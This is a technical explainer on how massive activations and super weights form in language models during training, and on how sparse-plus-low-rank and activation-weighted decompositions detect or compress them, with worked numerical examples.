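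Chance determines which coordinates become massive. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed have entirely different leading coordinates: 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the default version, the eventual top three were already in place after about 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Coordinate 2533 in Llama-2-7B probably became massive by chance too.

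#### Growth against weight decay

Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. Write w for the writer rows of one coordinate, λ for the strength of the decay, and D for the part of Adam's update that lengthens w. The length of w then changes at a rate proportional to

D − λ‖w‖.

McClendon and colleagues found that the peak activation falls roughly as λ^(−1/2) when they varied λ from 0.05 to 0.4, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. If the activation is proportional to ‖w‖, this implies that D behaves like c/‖w‖ for some constant c. Growth then stops when c/‖w‖ = λ‖w‖, which gives ‖w‖ = √(c/λ).

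They inferred the form of D from the peaks, so the peaks can't also confirm it. The growth before the peak is a separate check. If D = c/‖w‖ and there is little decay, ‖w‖² grows at a constant rate, so ‖w‖ grows like the square root of time. They measured this growth before the peak.

When training continued from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the median size of all activations kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% with the usual declining rate. Weight decay therefore caused the median to fall, but the massive activation itself levelled off at a constant learning rate.

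Adam's scaling is needed to keep the large coordinates large. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient pushed their weights outward at a relative rate of about 0.0001, compared with a decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam divided the gradient by its recent size, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates but was close to zero for randomly chosen ones. Under Adam, a weak but consistent gradient can therefore keep a row large.

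#### Activations can shrink while the weights grow

After the peak, the simple balance no longer holds. In the 51-million-parameter model, the length of the writer rows rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. So the activation fell by almost a fifth even though the weights that produce it were still growing. McClendon and colleagues don't know why. The neurons feeding the coordinate may have become less active, or their contributions may have begun to cancel each other out.

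The measured lengths combine many layers, so they can't be compared with the detection threshold of a single matrix. They also don't show whether a row contains one super weight or thousands of moderately large ones.

#### Fewer coordinates carry more of the vector

In Pythia-410M, the three leading coordinates made up 55% of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. Most of the increase came from growth in these three, and the rest from the decline of coordinates that had once been nearly as large. Adam's updates opposed weight decay with similar strength in the coordinates that stayed large and those that later collapsed, so this doesn't explain which ones stayed large.

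The three remaining coordinates partly duplicate one another. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of them reduced the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, but zeroing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Zeroing one coordinate at a time would therefore underestimate how much the model depends on them.

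## Separating a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part

A list of the largest weights misses patterns spread over the whole matrix, and a list of singular values misses most single large weights. Another approach is to look for both at once by writing the matrix as

W = S + L,

where S is sparse, meaning that it has few nonzero entries, and L has low rank, meaning that it has few nonzero singular values. A rotation of W leaves the rank of L unchanged but generally makes S dense, so the split depends on the coordinates.

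Robust principal component analysis separates a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part. For example, if each column holds one frame of a surveillance video, the fixed background forms the low-rank part and people walking past form the sparse part. Weight matrices are harder to separate this way because a super weight is both sparse and low-rank.

### The convex programme and its guarantees

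Finding the sparsest S and the lowest-rank L directly is computationally intractable in general. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, replace it with a convex problem:

minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = W.

Here ‖L‖_* is the sum of the singular values of L, ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the magnitudes of the entries of S, and λ = 1/√max(m, n). They prove that the solution recovers the true S and L exactly, with high probability, under two conditions.

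The first is that the singular vectors of L are spread out. If L has rank r and singular vectors u_k and v_k, there must be a small number μ such that, for every row i and column j,

```
Σ_k u_ik²  ≤ μr/m        Σ_k v_jk²  ≤ μr/n        |Σ_k u_ik v_jk| ≤ √(μr/(mn))
```

For a single pattern with flat singular vectors, μ = 1. The theorem allows a rank up to a constant times min(m, n)/(μ log² max(m, n)).

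The second condition is that the nonzero entries of S are at random positions. They can then have any size and sign and make up a fixed fraction of the matrix. Large weights in trained models aren't always at random positions. In OLMo-7B, for example, they are concentrated in certain rows.

Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, give a guarantee without random positions. Let d be the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of S. Let c be the largest length that any coordinate axis keeps when projected onto the space spanned by the left singular vectors of L, or onto the space spanned by the right ones. Recovery is exact for a suitable λ if

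d × c < 1/12.

If L is one flat pattern in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, c is 1/64, so S can have up to five nonzero entries in each row and column. This limit is much stricter than the one for random positions, but the condition is only sufficient, so recovery may succeed well beyond it.

### Why a super weight can go in either part

Both papers use the matrix e_ie_jᵀ, with a single 1 in row i and column j, to show that the split is not always unique. It has one nonzero entry and rank one, so it could be all of S or all of L. The theorems therefore exclude such matrices as choices for L. If L were a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix of this kind, μ would have to be 45 million, and c would be 1, which rules out even one nonzero entry in S.

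Rows and columns cause the same difficulty. A flat row requires μ = 4,096 and a flat column requires μ = 11,008, and c is 1 for both. A row or column in S can also cancel part of L. If S contains only the negative of L's first column, W has a first column of zeros and usually the same rank as L. W is then low-rank on its own, so no method could detect S from W.

The convex programme still returns an answer in these cases, and one can calculate it. A pattern of strength θ adds θ to the objective if it goes in L, and λ times the sum of its magnitudes if it goes in S. For a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix that contains only one flat pattern, these amounts are as follows.

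| Pattern | Cost in L | Cost in S | Where the programme puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | θ | 0.0095θ | S |
| Column | θ | 0.61θ | S |
| Row | θ | θ | either, or divided between them |
| Spread pattern | θ | 64θ | L |

A row with Gaussian entries goes in S because its penalty there is only 0.8θ, since uneven entries have a smaller total magnitude for the same Euclidean length. A slightly larger λ would put the flat row in L. The programme therefore puts a super weight in S however large its singular value, but only because λ makes its penalty lower in S than in L.

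To capture whole rows, one can restrict S to a few complete rows. *D-SLR* (2026) combines such a row-sparse part with a low-rank part.

#### The order of the steps also matters

Compression methods usually fix the rank r of L and the number k of nonzero entries in S, and minimise the squared error. *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM* (2026) first moves the largest weights to S and then computes a truncated singular value decomposition of the rest, so a very large weight always goes in S.

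In *OATS*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) instead alternate between updating the two parts. Starting with S = 0, they set L to the r leading terms of the decomposition of W − S, then set S to the k largest entries of W − L, and repeat both steps 80 times.

Suppose a noise matrix of the same 4,096 × 11,008 shape contains one weight of 200σ, L has rank one and S can hold a thousand entries. In the first round, L takes 97% of the weight and leaves about 6σ for S. Only 194σ remains for the next decomposition, so L captures a slightly smaller share and S takes more. S holds 35σ after five rounds and about 131σ after ten. The remaining 69σ is below the detection threshold of 82σ, so L no longer captures any of the weight, and S takes all 200σ in the eleventh round. Stopping earlier would leave the weight divided between L and S.

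Zagitov and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix, restored Llama-2-7B's super weight to within 0.0001. So a low-rank part can supply a super weight, even though storing it in the sparse part is the more obvious choice.

### Trained matrices also have a bulk

*SALAAD* (2026) applied robust principal component analysis to an ordinarily trained Llama-style model with a billion parameters. The low-rank parts had high effective rank, and the sparse parts were only moderately sparse. On a model trained to have a sparse-plus-low-rank structure, the same procedure recovered statistics close to their true values.

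They conclude that ordinary training doesn't produce matrices of this form. That is true of the whole matrix, but the result doesn't rule out a few large weights and a few strong patterns on top of a bulk. S and L must add up to W exactly, so between them they have to include the bulk, which is neither sparse nor low-rank.

A better model for a weight matrix is W = S + L + N, where N is the bulk. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) relaxes the convex programme to allow small noise in every entry, and proves that the error in L is at most proportional to the noise level. That guarantee is of limited use here because the bulk is so large in total. In a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, the bulk's Frobenius norm is about 6,700σ, far more than any single large weight.

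The sparse part S of a compression method can contain many weights that are not outliers. With Zhang and Papyan's settings for Llama-3-8B at 50% compression, S keeps 35% of all the weights, and the low-rank part L has a rank of about 478 in the down-projections.

### Weighting the matrix by its inputs

A weight W_ij contributes W_ij x_j to the output, so its effect depends on how large input j usually is. Neither the size of the weight nor the singular values of W contain this information. Activation-aware methods therefore minimise the error in the outputs instead of the error in the weights. Let x_t be the inputs collected from some sample text, and let C be the sum of x_tx_tᵀ over all tokens. (This is the inputs' covariance matrix, apart from scaling and subtracting the mean.) The total squared output error is

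Σ_t ‖Wx_t − (S + L)x_t‖² = ‖(W − S − L)C^(1/2)‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries. Makni, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *HASSLE-free*, show that several compression methods differ mainly in how much of C they use:

- **None of it.** If C is replaced by the identity matrix, the best S for a given L keeps the largest entries of W − L, and the best L for a given S is an ordinary truncated decomposition.
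- **Only its diagonal.** Let D be the diagonal matrix with D_jj = √C_jj, the overall size of input j. The sparse step then keeps the entries with the largest |W_ij|D_jj. The low-rank step truncates the decomposition of (W − S)D and multiplies the result by D⁻¹. This is what OATS does.
- **All of it.** HASSLE-free also uses the correlations between inputs. It chooses S with an existing pruning method and finds L by gradient descent.

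The square of the score |W_ij|D_jj is exactly the total squared output error from setting that one weight to zero, whatever the correlations between inputs. Correlations affect this error only when several weights change together.

#### How much the weighting helps

Zhang and Papyan removed 40% of the parameters in the layers of Phi-3-mini that they compressed, with and without the weighting D. When they chose the sparse entries across each whole matrix, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 19.21 without D and 11.68 with it, compared with 9.50 for the original model. D improved MMLU accuracy much less, from 62.5% to 64.4%.

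Using all of C, as HASSLE-free does, helps further in most tests. Makni and colleagues compressed Llama-3-8B with an L of rank 64 and an S that keeps two of every four consecutive weights. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 14.42 with OATS and 12.66 with HASSLE-free, compared with 6.14 for the original model. With a sparser S and a larger L, OATS was slightly better than HASSLE-free on WikiText-2 (14.54 versus 15.03) but worse on two other datasets.

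#### Bringing a hidden weight to the top of the spectrum

The square of the largest singular value of the weighted matrix WC^(1/2) is the greatest total squared output along any single direction. A weight on a very active input can therefore dominate the spectrum of WC^(1/2) without affecting the spectrum of W.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, only D matters. In that case, a 4,096 × 11,008 noise matrix with a weight of 50σ in column j has no spike when input j is as large as the others, because 50σ is well below the threshold. D multiplies the whole column, so a spike appears once input j is about 1.28 times as large as the others.

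Inputs to a down-projection can differ by far more than this. Suppose neuron j has a value of 1,000 on the first token of a 2,048-token passage, and all other values are about 1. Neuron j's root-mean-square value is then 22. The weighted matrix has a top singular value of about 1,800σ, and its bulk edge is still at 169σ.

A column of ordinary noise on the same neuron would produce a singular value of about 1,420σ, so the spike alone doesn't show that the column contains a large weight. The left singular vector distinguishes the two cases, because 38% of its squared length is on the 50σ weight's row when that weight is present, while no row has as much as 1% when the column is only noise.

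The weighted spectrum also depends on the text used to compute the covariances. *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation* (2025) decomposed a model's matrices using covariances from WikiText-2 and, separately, from the Penn Treebank, and discarded the 1,024 smallest components each time. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 6.35 with the WikiText-2 covariances and 8.69 with the Penn Treebank covariances. *CARE* (2026), which compresses attention matrices, computes its covariances from text in the domain of interest.

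### Storing a few weights exactly

Zagitov and colleagues applied HASSLE-free to the Llama-2-7B down-projection that contains the super weight. The compressed matrix recovered 95% of the original activation magnitude. The method mostly selected weights in the same columns as the super weight and other outliers, which is expected because its score multiplies each whole column by the size of its input.

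They also tested whether storing a few weights exactly could make a much cruder compression method, called tensor train, usable. Tensor train reshapes a matrix into an array with many dimensions and approximates that array with a chain of small arrays. Before compressing each matrix, they set aside either one in a million or one in two million of its weights, which is about 45 or 23 weights for a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix.

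Storing a few weights separately substantially reduced the loss of quality from compressing many layers of GPT-J 6B, an open model released in 2021, but made almost no difference in Llama-2-7B. Selecting those weights by size alone worked about as well as using the activation-weighted score, so the experiment gives no evidence that weighting by activations matters when so few weights are stored.

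The Llama-2-7B result provides little evidence about super weights. The paper's standard schedule compresses only layers 16 to 23 of that model, and the super weight is in layer 1. If the stored-entry experiment followed this schedule, it left the super weight unchanged.

Zagitov and colleagues give two formulas for the activation-weighted score, a product and a quotient. The product, which they give for this experiment, is almost certainly the intended one. They describe the score as inspired by HASSLE-free, which uses a product, and a quotient would favour weights that have little effect because their inputs are small. It is unclear from the paper which formula the code for the layer-17 control used.

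### One small matrix under every measurement

A 400 × 400 example shows how the measurements differ. Start with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, for which the detection threshold is 20σ and the bulk edge is 40σ, and add three structures:

1. Set one entry to 10σ, half the threshold.
2. Double the standard deviation of the weights in a different row.
3. Add 0.15σ to or subtract it from every entry, with the signs in a balanced rank-one pattern of total strength 60σ.

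The formulas for large matrices predict approximately the following results. The decomposition uses alternating steps, with L limited to rank two and S to 20 nonzero entries.

| Measurement | Large entry | Large row | Spread pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights (about 4.5σ in noise) | 10σ | about 6σ | no sign |
| Entry kurtosis (3.12 in total) | adds about 0.06 | adds about 0.06 | no sign |
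| Row lengths (typically 20σ) | 22.5σ | 40σ | no sign |
| Singular values above the edge | none | 46σ | 67σ |
| Inverse participation ratio of the left vector (0.0075 if random) | no vector of its own | 0.44 | 0.0036 |
| Inverse participation ratio of the right vector | no vector of its own | 0.0075 | 0.0036 |
| Decomposition | S | L | L |

The kurtosis is clearly above 3, since chance would change it by only about 0.01, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an entry, a row or both. The row lengths are enough to identify the large row. The row with the large entry is borderline, because noise alone would produce a row that long in roughly a quarter of such matrices.

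The singular values show two spikes, but the inverse participation ratios are needed to see that the 46σ spike comes from a single row. Its left singular vector has two thirds of its squared length on one coordinate, while both singular vectors of the 67σ spike spread their squared length more evenly than random directions do. Shuffling the entries would remove both spikes, and the 10σ entry is too small to create a new one.

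The decomposition finds all three structures, but it puts both the large row and the spread pattern in L, so one still has to examine the singular vectors of L to tell them apart. S contains the large entry, and its other 19 entries are the largest remaining noise. If L were limited to rank one, it would contain the spread pattern, and S would contain the large entry, about 15 weights from the large row and a few from elsewhere. The row would then look like a set of separate outliers.

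None of these measurements shows how much each structure affects the outputs. If the input to the 10σ entry's column is ten times the size of the others, the weighted matrix WD has a new top singular value of about 227σ, far above the spread pattern's 67σ. About 20% of the squared length of the corresponding left singular vector is on the row containing the 10σ entry, although that entry had no singular vector of its own in W.
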